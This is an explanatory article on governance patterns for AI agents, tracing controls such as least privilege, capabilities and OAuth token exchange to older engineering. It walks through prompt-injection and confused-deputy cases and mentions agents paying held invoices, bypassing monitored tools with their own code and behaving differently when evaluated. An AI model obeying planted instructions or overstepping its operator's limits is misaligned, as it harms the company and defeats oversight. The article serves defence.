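# Governance patterns for AI agents and where they come from

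## What is a governance pattern, and why do AI agents need one?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, decides which actions to take to complete a task and in what order. An agent can search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money, often with no person checking each step. A governance pattern is a reusable design that limits, checks, approves, records or reverses what an agent does. For example, a payment service might hold every payment to a new supplier until a person approves it. Most of these designs are older than agents, and engineers took them from computer security, distributed systems, financial controls and control theory. The assumptions behind them do not always hold for software that a language model controls.

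### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured message that names an outside program and the values to pass to it. For a tool call, the software runs the program, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

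The prompt is also the agent's short-term memory, since it holds the earlier messages and results. When it grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. Many agents also have a longer-term store they can search for documents or notes from past tasks.

Not every program that contains a language model is an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, whose models direct their own steps, from workflows, where programmers fix the steps in code and the model only fills them in. The distinction matters for governance because anyone can inspect a workflow's possible steps in its code.

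Most governance patterns exploit a gap in the loop. The model never touches the bank account; it writes a request, and other software carries the request out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, accordingly distinguishes the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. Software that sits between the request and the action can refuse, delay or record the call, whatever the model wrote.

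A procurement agent, for example, reads suppliers' emails, looks up contracts, updates the ledger and pays invoices. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $18,400. The model requests the text of the email, finds an order number in it and requests the contract for that order. The contract price matches the invoice, so the model requests a ledger entry, then a payment, and finishes with a short message to the accounts team. This sequence of steps is the agent's execution path for the task. No programmer wrote the path down, and if the prices had differed, the model might have asked the supplier about it, searched for a later amendment to the contract, or paid anyway.

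The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar agent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the scenario, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts for convenience, and reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, and can use it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

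Companies are already trying out parts of this. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports that BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a pilot in October 2026 of agents that pay invoices through suppliers' websites. These agents handle invoices that are already approved, so their job is narrower than the example agent's.

### What makes a design a pattern

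The word "pattern" comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who wanted to describe good solutions to recurring building problems in a form that others could reuse "a million times over, without ever doing it the same way twice". Ward Cunningham and Kent Beck brought the idea into software in 1987 with five patterns for novice programmers, according to Brad Appleton's essay on its history. According to Coplien's *A Pattern Definition*, the idea became popular with the 1995 book *Design Patterns*, and people have since applied it well beyond code.

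EuroPLoP's *About Patterns* lists the conventional parts of a pattern description: the context in which the solution applies, the problem and its "forces" (the demands that pull against one another), the solution, and the consequences, including the bad ones. In a pattern for the procurement agent, the context might be that the agent can pay invoices unattended. The problem is that a mistaken payment is hard to get back. The forces are speed, which was the reason for having the agent, and care, which takes staff time. A reviewer who faces hundreds of requests a day will also stop reading them properly. The solution is a component outside the agent that holds any payment above a set amount until a named person approves it. The consequences are that large payments take longer and that three invoices just under the limit still go through unexamined.

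Software engineers also expect a pattern to have a record of repeated use. Appleton mentions a "rule of three" for showing that a solution recurs, and calls a design that hasn't yet been proven a "proto-pattern". By that standard, many designs for agents are still proto-patterns. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) defines patterns for agents much as EuroPLoP does, but validates its framework on a single case, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The older practices behind these designs usually meet the standard easily. Accounts departments, for example, have long required a second signature on large payments, but their experience doesn't show whether the second signature helps as much when the first signatory is a program that can produce a thousand requests an hour.

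The phrase "governance pattern" has a wider meaning in earlier work on AI. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to arrangements among people and institutions, such as regulation, technical standards and regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under relaxed rules. It classed features of the software itself as "product patterns". For agents, "governance pattern" now mostly means these software features, because governing an agent means governing a stream of individual actions.

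A governance pattern in this sense differs from training, which adjusts the model to produce some outputs more often and others less. Instructions in the prompt have a similar effect without changing the model. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent instructed never to email customer data without approval is less likely to do so, but nothing stops the email if the model requests it anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use.

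Written company policy has the opposite weakness. A finance manual rule that forbids payments over $10,000 without a signature is definite, but it has no effect on the agent until someone builds a payment service that rejects such payments when no approval is attached. Lu and colleagues similarly complained that AI ethics principles without further guidance leave practitioners with little more than "truisms". Training, policy and patterns still depend on one another, since policy sets the limit, a pattern such as the payment service enforces it, and a well-trained model tries to exceed it less often.

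### Why ordinary software controls fit agents imperfectly

Companies have controlled automated systems for decades, and *The CASE Framework* (2026) explains why they cannot control AI agents the same way. Conventional automation follows a fixed sequence, so engineers can work out its behaviour at design time. Approving the program therefore amounts to approving what it will do, which is not true of an agent. Kaptein and colleagues trace the difference to five properties.

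One problem is that agents can behave differently each time they run the same task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models the same 200 research questions ten times each, with three simple tools. Ten identical runs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models on office tasks such as scheduling and email. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. Over 1,140 runs, the order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity between runs of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, which are the values the model passes to each tool, were less consistent, at 0.69, and agreement on them fell to 0.52 when requests were vague.

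Yagubyan found that this variation in arguments did not predict failure, because much of it was harmless, such as different wording in a search. That finding is hard to apply to payments, where the arguments are an amount and an account number. Both experiments also used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and current models may be more consistent. But on 5.5 to 10 percent of Mehta's questions, a model took nearly the same path every time and usually reached a wrong answer. Even a perfectly repeatable model would take different paths in a live inbox, because the emails change from one hour to the next.

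Agents also choose their tools at run time. A reviewer can list every system a conventional invoice script contacts, and in what order. For the procurement agent, the reviewer can list the tools, but the model chooses their order and arguments during the task. The number of steps also varies. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and on a longer path an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent over its whole path, not only by its final result. It also describes failures as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic, which makes an average success rate a poor guide to risk.

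An agent that can write and run code could write its own program for sending email, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. Kaptein and colleagues called this an emerging concern in March 2026, since most agents in companies did not have unrestricted use of code. Programming agents are the exception, because running commands is central to their job. A company can avoid much of the problem with a procurement agent by not letting it run code.

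Finally, agents delegate to other agents, and some create new ones for parts of a task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them. Controls that work on each agent separately can miss what happens between them. *The CASE Framework* points out that knowing a safeguard steadies one agent doesn't help an engineer predict how trouble would spread among two hundred.

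### When permitted steps add up to a violation

These properties matter most in combination, because the violations that organisations worry about often come from a sequence of actions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database query followed by an email to an outsider, two ordinary steps that together may leak confidential data.

The procurement agent can leak confidential information without any attacker. Suppose supplier B emails to ask whether its quote is competitive. The agent looks up the company's contracts, finds the confidential price that supplier A charges, and mentions it in its reply to get a better offer. This breaks the company's promise of confidentiality to supplier A. A permission system would not stop it, since the agent is allowed to read contracts and send email, and needs to do both for its job. A filter that scans outgoing messages for personal data would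 not stop it either, because a price isn't personal data. Even a manager who approves the email may not know where the price came from. To catch the violation, a checker needs a record of what the agent read earlier, which is the idea behind path-based policies.

In another example, an email asks a company to send a supplier's future payments to a new bank account. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays the next invoice a week later. If the email was forged, the company loses the money. Many accounts departments guard against this by having different people update supplier records and pay invoices. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can defeat such controls by combining these jobs under a single identity.

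### Where the designs come from

Security engineering developed around computers that many people and programs shared. Its central problem is an adversary who will look for any way to read, change or use what is not theirs. Engineers therefore try to give each user and program only the access it needs, and to overlap safeguards so that one failure does not expose everything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security and apply these principles to them. They also concede that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work well for agents. Agents are hard to secure because even a legitimate agent with legitimate access can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

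Distributed systems engineering deals with computers that work together over a network, and mostly with accidental failures. One machine can stop while the others continue, and a machine waiting for a reply often cannot tell whether the other machine is slow or has stopped. A travel booking system might reserve the flight and then fail before it reserves the hotel. Engineers try to contain such failures and bring the separate systems back into agreement. Milosevic and Rabhi draw on an international standard from this field, which describes a joint activity through the roles, permissions and obligations of its participants, whether people or software.

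Compliance and internal control exist because organisations must trust people with money and power, and those people can abuse the access they are given. Accountants, auditors and regulators therefore developed ways to divide authority, require evidence before important acts and let outsiders check afterwards what happened. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) applies several of these to agents, including approval for sensitive operations and records of who authorised each action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes this tradition as the main model, arguing that institutions govern physicians, judges and financial officers through requirements at the point of action, without monitoring their deliberations. This is attractive when nobody can fully inspect a model's reasoning. But physicians and judges also train for years and know they can lose their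 licences or posts. An agent has no career to protect, so its governance must rely more on the requirements at the point of action.

Control theory concerns machines that must keep some quantity near a target while conditions change. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and an autopilot does it for the heading of an aircraft. The machine measures the gap between the target and the actual state, then acts to reduce it without correcting so hard that it overshoots. *The CASE Framework* draws on control theory for single agents because engineers have used it on self-acting machines since the first servomechanisms, which are motors that correct their own position. But the method depends on measuring the gap, and no instrument measures how far a procurement agent has strayed from what its employer wanted.

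## Who has proposed patterns for agents, and where do they say each came from?

Most of the published advice on governing agents is about a year old or less. Its authors include an AI company, a volunteer security group, several governments and academics. They agree on much of what to do: give an agent few permissions, keep a person in charge of serious actions and keep good records. They say less about where these ideas came from, and they rarely ask whether an old idea still works when a language model chooses the actions.

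### What companies and governments recommend

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) appeared when agents were still mostly experiments. It recommends seven practices for developers and users: testing whether an agent suits the task, restricting its actions and requiring approval for serious ones, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity readable to people, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to someone, and ensuring that a person can always stop it. The authors treated the list as a starting point and raised open questions, such as how to stop an agent halfway through a task without doing harm. They cited few earlier sources for the practices, but most of the seven have since appeared in government guidance under older names from security.

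The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation known for its ranking of security flaws in web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ties most of its ten entries to real incidents. In one incident, EchoLeak, hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Other entries cover poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and polished explanations that persuade a human reviewer to approve something harmful.

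OWASP's list covers risks, so governance patterns appear in it only as remedies. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes one of them, "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. The name adapts least privilege, the older rule that a program should have only the permissions its job needs, but least agency also limits what the agent may do on its own with those permissions. Least privilege allows the procurement agent to pay invoices because its job requires it, but under least agency the company might have the agent only prepare each payment and let someone else decide whether to make it.

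Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework starts from management more than from security. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it builds on an earlier policy, a general AI framework from 2020. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises its four parts: organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. In May the authority added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

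The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies are much more explicit about where their patterns come from in the joint guidance they published in May 2026. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. They say each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The sources they name include least privilege, defence in depth (overlapping safeguards), OAuth (a standard for giving one program limited access to another) and zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network).

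They also borrow separation of duties, the accounting rule that no single party may both initiate and approve a sensitive action. Their version gives agents roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so the component that reads a supplier's email need not be the one that can pay the supplier. They take the "confused deputy" from computer security, where it means a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. They take System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from safety engineering, where it is a method for finding accidents that arise from how parts interact, even when no part has failed.

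The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, has published mostly plans rather than patterns. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines for industry standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent identity. Booth (2026) has since written about agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

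NIST's other project adapts controls from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular kinds of AI system. Each adaptation is called an overlay, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as a fully specified set of controls, with extra guidance, derived by tailoring a standard baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. At the start of December 2026, the project's site had no draft of either. Its one outline, from January, was for predictive AI. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate baseline in place, so a small firm would have a lot of work to do before it could use the overlay.

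The project's title changed in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The list of planned overlays still covers the same kinds of system.

None of these documents has legal force of its own, unlike the EU's AI Act. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes Singapore's framework as a best-practice guide, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as apply to them. But voluntary guidance can lead to requirements. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to comment early on NIST's agent standards, before those standards influence procurement requirements and the actions of supervisors. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also report that products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft already refer to or embed OWASP's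 earlier work on agent threats, so a customer may follow it without having chosen to.

### Two research catalogues

Milosevic and Rabhi describe 46 patterns for agents and place five of them under governance and control. The five cover regulatory compliance, access control, audit trails, languages for writing policies, and protecting private data when training models. Human approval, validation and monitoring also concern governance, but the catalogue puts them in other categories.

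They rely on an international standard, the enterprise language of Open Distributed Processing. Its most useful feature for agents is a set of three tokens: burdens (obligations), permits (permissions) and embargoes (prohibitions). In their clinical trial system, a matching agent holds a permit to evaluate whether a patient is eligible. An embargo stops every AI agent from making the final decision, and a physician holds the burden of making it. One participant can pass a burden to another, and the record of these transfers should always lead back to a legally responsible person or organisation.

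Tokens make it possible to state rules precisely enough for software to check. One of the rules, slightly simplified, is:

permit(access data, agent *a*, patient *p*) → burden(consent, patient *p*) discharged

In words, no agent may hold a permit to read a patient's data unless someone has already fulfilled the duty to obtain that patient's consent. Milosevic and Rabhi argue that such properties can be proved from the specification, and that software can then monitor the tokens while the system runs. The proof covers only the tokens, so it can show that a physician made the enrolment decision but not that the physician thought about the agent's recommendation before accepting it.

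Milosevic and Rabhi also distinguish obligations, which participants can delegate, from intentions, which they can't. A physician can hand a colleague the duty to decide, but the colleague has to form their own intention to keep the patient safe. The same applies when one agent hands a task to another, so even a perfect record of delegation doesn't show that the second agent kept the original purpose. XMPro, an industrial software company, has built a version of the tokens into its multi-agent product under the name "Rules of Engagement".

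In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) derive 12 patterns from what they call system theory. They divide an agent into five subsystems, for reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents, and then look for designs that solve recurring problems between the subsystems. Their method has little in common with STPA apart from the name "system theory", because STPA is used to find hazards and they are mainly trying to give agents a cleaner structure.

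They trace several patterns to the 1995 book *Design Patterns*, by Erich Gamma and colleagues. Their "Tool Use" pattern puts a standard interface between the agent and its tools. It combines the book's Proxy, a stand-in that controls access to another component, with its Adapter, which translates between incompatible components. Their "Controller" checks the agent's behaviour against ethical principles. They model it on the book's Observer, in which a component notifies others whenever its state changes.

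Dao and colleagues acknowledge that many of the underlying ideas are old and that their framework is "primarily conceptual". They applied it to ReAct, a common agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. They found that ReAct has no way to validate what the agent observes and no robust way to recover from tool errors, and they proposed patterns to fill both gaps. They did not build or measure the improved version, so the catalogue is more useful as a vocabulary than as evidence that the patterns work.

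### Testing whether a borrowed design still works

A new design can cite an older one without sharing its strengths. A better test is whether the property that made the older design work still holds for agents. If it holds with little or no change, engineers can adopt the older design directly. If they have to rebuild part of the mechanism to preserve the property, the result is a structural transfer. If the property is lost, the older design is only an analogy.

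OAuth is an example of direct adoption. The clinical trial system controls access to patient records through SMART on FHIR, a healthcare standard that uses OAuth. An application receives a token that specifies what it may access, and the server checks the token before releasing a record. Because the server enforces the limit, the design works even if the application is untrustworthy. This is still true when the application contains a language model, since the check doesn't depend on how the application came to make the request. The token can't show whether the agent has a good reason to read the record, but the same is true for ordinary applications.

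Burden tokens need more changes to work for agents. Among people and companies, obligations work partly because whoever accepts one can suffer for neglecting it. An agent can't, and it may lose track of an obligation when software condenses its prompt. Milosevic and Rabhi therefore describe a separate control layer that enforces the constraints and carries out approved actions, whatever the agent recommends. That makes their tokens a structural transfer, and a stronger one for embargoes than for burdens, because the control layer can block a forbidden payment but can't make an agent carry out a required check properly. It can still detect that the check is missing.

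The cyber agencies also recommend reputation and trust scores for agents, with trust falling after anomalous behaviour. Online marketplaces use similar scores for sellers. In *Reputation Systems* (2000), Paul Resnick and colleagues explained that these scores depend on sellers expecting to stay in business, because a bad rating then reduces their future sales. An agent loses nothing when its score falls, and the score may describe a model that the vendor has since replaced. The agent's score therefore resembles a seller's rating but doesn't work as an incentive. It can still be useful as an alarm if a low score automatically reduces the agent's permissions.

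The table below applies the test to 13 patterns. Several of the ideas behind them come from early work on shared computers. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a small component that checks every attempt to use data or programs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege and fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga, a long transaction split into steps, with later actions that can compensate for them. That year David Clark and David Wilson also turned the accountant's separation of duties into a model for computer security.

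Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta showed in 1991 how to link time-stamped documents so that nobody could alter one without detection. ISO/IEC 15414, the standard behind Milosevic and Rabhi's tokens, first appeared in 2002. Michael Nygard's *Release It!* (2007) popularised the software circuit breaker, which stops calls to a failing service and later tests whether to resume them. RFC 6749, an internet standard from 2012, defines the current core of OAuth. NIST published its zero trust architecture, SP 800-207, in 2020.

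| Pattern for agents | Ancestor | Source text and date | What made the ancestor work | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine that checks each tool call | Reference monitor | Anderson, 1972 | No request can bypass the checker | Structural transfer |
| Permissions that match the task | Least privilege | Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975 | Someone knows in advance what the job needs | Structural transfer |
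| Refusal when the checker is unavailable | Fail-safe defaults | Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975 | Access requires a positive grant | Direct adoption |
| Compensation for completed steps | Saga | Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987 | Each step has a known compensating action | Structural transfer |
| Separate initiation and approval | Separation of duties | Clark and Wilson, 1987 | The two parties are unlikely to fail or cheat together | Structural transfer with a human approver; analogy with two copies of one model |
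| Tamper-evident audit trail | Linked time-stamps | Haber and Stornetta, 1991 | A change to one record breaks its link with the others | Direct adoption |
| Gateway for tool calls | Proxy | Gamma and colleagues, 1995 | The caller has no other route to the component | Direct adoption |
| Monitor of the agent's values | Observer | Gamma and colleagues, 1995 | The component reports every change in its state | Analogy |
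| Trust score for an agent | Reputation system | Resnick and colleagues, 2000 | A bad rating costs the party that receives it | Analogy |
| Burden, permit and embargo tokens | Enterprise language of Open Distributed Processing | ISO/IEC 15414, 2002 | Participants answer for the obligations they accept | Structural transfer |
| Automatic halt after repeated failures | Software circuit breaker | Nygard, 2007 | Software can detect and count failures | Structural transfer |
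| Limited access tokens | OAuth 2.0 | RFC 6749, 2012 | The server enforces limits without trusting the application | Direct adoption |
| Identity check on every request | Zero trust | SP 800-207, 2020 | A place inside the network earns no trust | Direct adoption |

The direct adoptions depend on a server, a log or a gateway, which works the same way whatever sends the request. The analogies originally depended on the party under control, such as a seller who cared about future sales or a component that reliably reported its own state. The structural transfers fall in between. For example, applying least privilege requires someone to work out beforehand what a program needs, but an agent chooses its steps during the task. The cyber agencies propose granting permissions for each subtask and revoking them as soon as it ends, which takes more machinery than a fixed list of permissions.

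### Do agents need new frameworks?

The cyber agencies place agents within existing security frameworks because agents run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. Treating agent security as a separate discipline would risk neglecting proven principles that already deal with those threats. NIST took a similar approach in its 2025 concept paper for the overlays. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST calls the risks of AI "distinct from traditional software" but expects organisations to adapt "familiar SP 800-53 controls" to them.

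In their guidance, the agencies acknowledge the limits of governance built for people. They also acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature, that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks specific to agents, and that analysing components one at a time is insufficient. An organisation can still make its security team responsible for agents, even if some of the team's tools don't work on them.

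Sotiropoulos and colleagues make a stronger case for novelty, writing that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. OWASP's list is less radical. Several of its entries, including credential abuse and vulnerable third-party components, are familiar problems in a new setting, and the remedies TechRepublic reports include input validation, least privilege and human oversight.

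Milosevic and Rabhi take a middle position, arguing that agents need some new patterns as well as adaptations of old ones, because agents are unpredictable, learn from experience and can produce collective behaviour that nobody designed. But their examples are weak evidence that governance needs new patterns. Reflexion, in which an agent critiques its earlier attempts, and Constitutional AI, in which a model follows a written set of principles, both influence what the model produces without putting a hard limit on what it can do. Their remaining example is communication between agents with obligation tokens, which come from the older standard.

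Incident response offers better evidence that something is new. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits, when neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a conventional cybersecurity incident. The harm may also have nothing to do with computer security; one example is an unauthorised financial transaction.

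Suppose the procurement agent pays an invoice that its manager had put on hold, because that was the quickest way to finish the task. That could be a control incident. If the agent had paid because of an instruction hidden in a supplier's email, the three agencies would attribute the payment mainly to the attacker.

The controls they recommend are nevertheless mostly old. Of the ten technical measures listed under the first practice, eight cite NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and another cites its guide to incident response. The only one without a reference is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope and limits of their task. The bigger change is that NIST, NSA and CISA tell engineers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which engineers have long expected of attackers but not of software they installed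 themselves.

This evidence suggests that agents mostly need familiar controls based on a more pessimistic assumption, plus a few new definitions and procedures. NIST's plans are consistent with this. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the existing incident response guide and exploring new resources for model developers as areas for future work.

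## How does an agent prove who it is and whose authority it uses?

When the procurement agent asks the finance system to pay an invoice, the finance system has to check that the request really comes from that agent (authentication) and decide whether the agent may make this payment (authorisation). The agent usually works for someone, say Maria in accounts, who has given it part of her authority (delegation). The finance system needs to know about this delegation because an agent working for Maria shouldn't be able to pay an invoice that she couldn't pay herself.

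The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent Maria's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, says people commonly do this. The finance system then authenticates the agent as Maria, gives it all of her permissions, including those it doesn't need, and logs the payment as hers. If the payment is wrong, neither Maria nor the company can show whether she or the agent made it.

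Giving the agent its own account makes the log accurate. But the agent works for many people and reads messages from outsiders, and its account needs enough permissions for all of its jobs. This leaves it open to a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into using permissions that they don't have themselves. This kind of attack is much older than AI agents.

### The confused deputy

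In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare offered a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler saved statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging information. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

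The compiler acted for both the operators and the user, but it could not indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using for a particular write. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

The procurement agent can make the same mistake. Suppose supplier B sends an invoice with a note asking the company to attach contract C-1047 to its payment confirmation, "so that we can match our records". C-1047 is supplier A's contract. The agent requests the contract, the database confirms that the agent may read it, and the agent emails it to supplier B. Supplier B had no access to the database, but it got the contract by naming it to an agent that had permission to read it.

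Tymshare's programmers could at least have added a check at the one place where users typed a file name. An agent can pick up a name from any email, web page or file it reads, so there is no single place to put the check.

### Requests that carry their own authority

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn had described a remedy in 1966, in a paper on computers that run many programs at once. In their design, a program refers to a file or other object through a capability, which combines a pointer to the object with the actions the holder may perform on it. The operating system keeps capabilities where programs can't forge them. A program can use a capability or pass it on, but it can't access a file just by knowing the file's name.

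On such a system, Tymshare's user would have had to give the compiler a capability to write to the billing file, but didn't have one. The compiler would have used its own capability for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. Mark Miller's thesis *Robust Composition* (2006) extended the idea to programs made of parts that don't fully trust one another. In his model, a part can hold a capability only if it started with it, created the object the capability refers to, or received the capability from another part that had it.

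A traditional objection to capabilities is that they are hard to take back once they have spread. Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro answered it in 2003 with an established technique. The owner shares a capability for a forwarder, a small component that relays requests to the real object, and switches the forwarder off to end access.

Ordinary software could look up who sent an invoice and give the procurement agent handles only for that supplier's order and contract. The contract tool would accept only these handles. "C-1047" in supplier B's note would be harmless text because the agent would have no handle for that contract. The software would disable the handles when the agent finished with the invoice.

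This works only if each task starts with a fresh set of handles. If the agent holds handles for both suppliers, the language model chooses which one to use, and supplier B's note can influence that choice. In the compiler, a programmer would have fixed the choice in advance. Capabilities for agents are therefore a structural transfer, since engineers have to add the separation between tasks that fixed code used to provide. Capabilities also don't prevent misuse of the authority a task needs, so supplier B can still try to persuade the agent to overpay it.

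SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, nevertheless recommends capabilities as a second line of defence against prompt injection. It compares injection to the fake faces people present to face recognition systems. The designers of those systems expect such attacks and don't rely on any single control. Even if an injection succeeds, the capabilities limit what the agent can do.

### A delegated request, step by step

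Many companies already use OAuth 2.0, whose access tokens provide some of the same protection. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, adds a procedure called token exchange, in which a program trades the tokens it has for one suited to its next request. The new token can allow impersonation, which makes the agent indistinguishable from Maria, or delegation, in which the token identifies both her and the agent.

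Suppose Maria asks the agent to deal with supplier B's invoice.

1. Maria signs in. The company's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, gives the agent's software a token that represents her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The agent's software also has a token that proves the agent's own identity, called the actor token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that lets the agent read contracts and create payments in the finance system.
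4. The server verifies both tokens. It checks that Maria has these permissions and that company policy lets this agent act for her, then signs a new token and returns it.
5. The software attaches the new token to the payment request. The finance system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers payments.

The main contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-authorisation-server",
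  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "contracts:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1796120100,
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The "iss" field gives the issuer, "aud" (audience) the system that should accept the token, and "scope" the permitted actions. The expiry time, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:15 a.m. on 1 December 2026. The software around the language model attaches the token, so the model never needs to see it and a malicious email can't persuade the model to reveal it.

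Now suppose the procurement agent hands part of the job, comparing the invoice with the contract, to a sub-agent. The sub-agent has to read the contract but has no reason to pay anyone. The procurement agent's software goes back to the authorisation server with its current token as the subject token and the sub-agent's identity token as the actor token. It asks for permission to read contracts and nothing more. The server returns this:

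```
{
  "iss": "company-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "finance-system",
  "scope": "contracts:read",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "contract-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" }
  }
}
```

Maria is still the subject. The outer "act" field identifies the sub-agent now acting, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated to it. The token expires at 10:05, ten minutes before the first one. If the sub-agent follows hidden instructions in the contract and tries to send money, the finance system will reject the request because the token doesn't cover payments.

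The token would not stop supplier B's trick with C-1047, though, since "contracts:read" applies to every contract that Maria may read. NIST mentions an OAuth extension that deals with this problem, Rich Authorization Requests. It lets a program request much more specific permission, such as to access one contract or make one payment of $18,400 to a particular account.

### Where the agent's own identity comes from

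Token exchange works only if the agent can already prove its identity. Developers often give an agent an API key, a long secret string that it sends with each request. NIST objects that the key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. NIST adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Locking the key in a secure store doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent then needs another secret to open the store.

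The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), a standard for giving identities to running software, avoids the need for an initial secret. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation, a small helper program runs on each machine. When the procurement agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper without presenting a password or key. The helper finds out from the operating system which process made the request, then checks the process's properties, such as the user account it runs under and the software package it came from, against a list that administrators have prepared. If they match, the helper supplies a short-lived certificate that identifies the process as the procurement agent. The agent can then use the certificate, or a token issued in the same way, to prove its identity when it needs access to something.

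SPIFFE works for agents with little change because it identifies the running software, regardless of how that software chooses its actions. That identity includes no information about the agent's prompt or memory. If an attacker poisons an agent's memory, the agent still gets the same certificate because its code hasn't changed.

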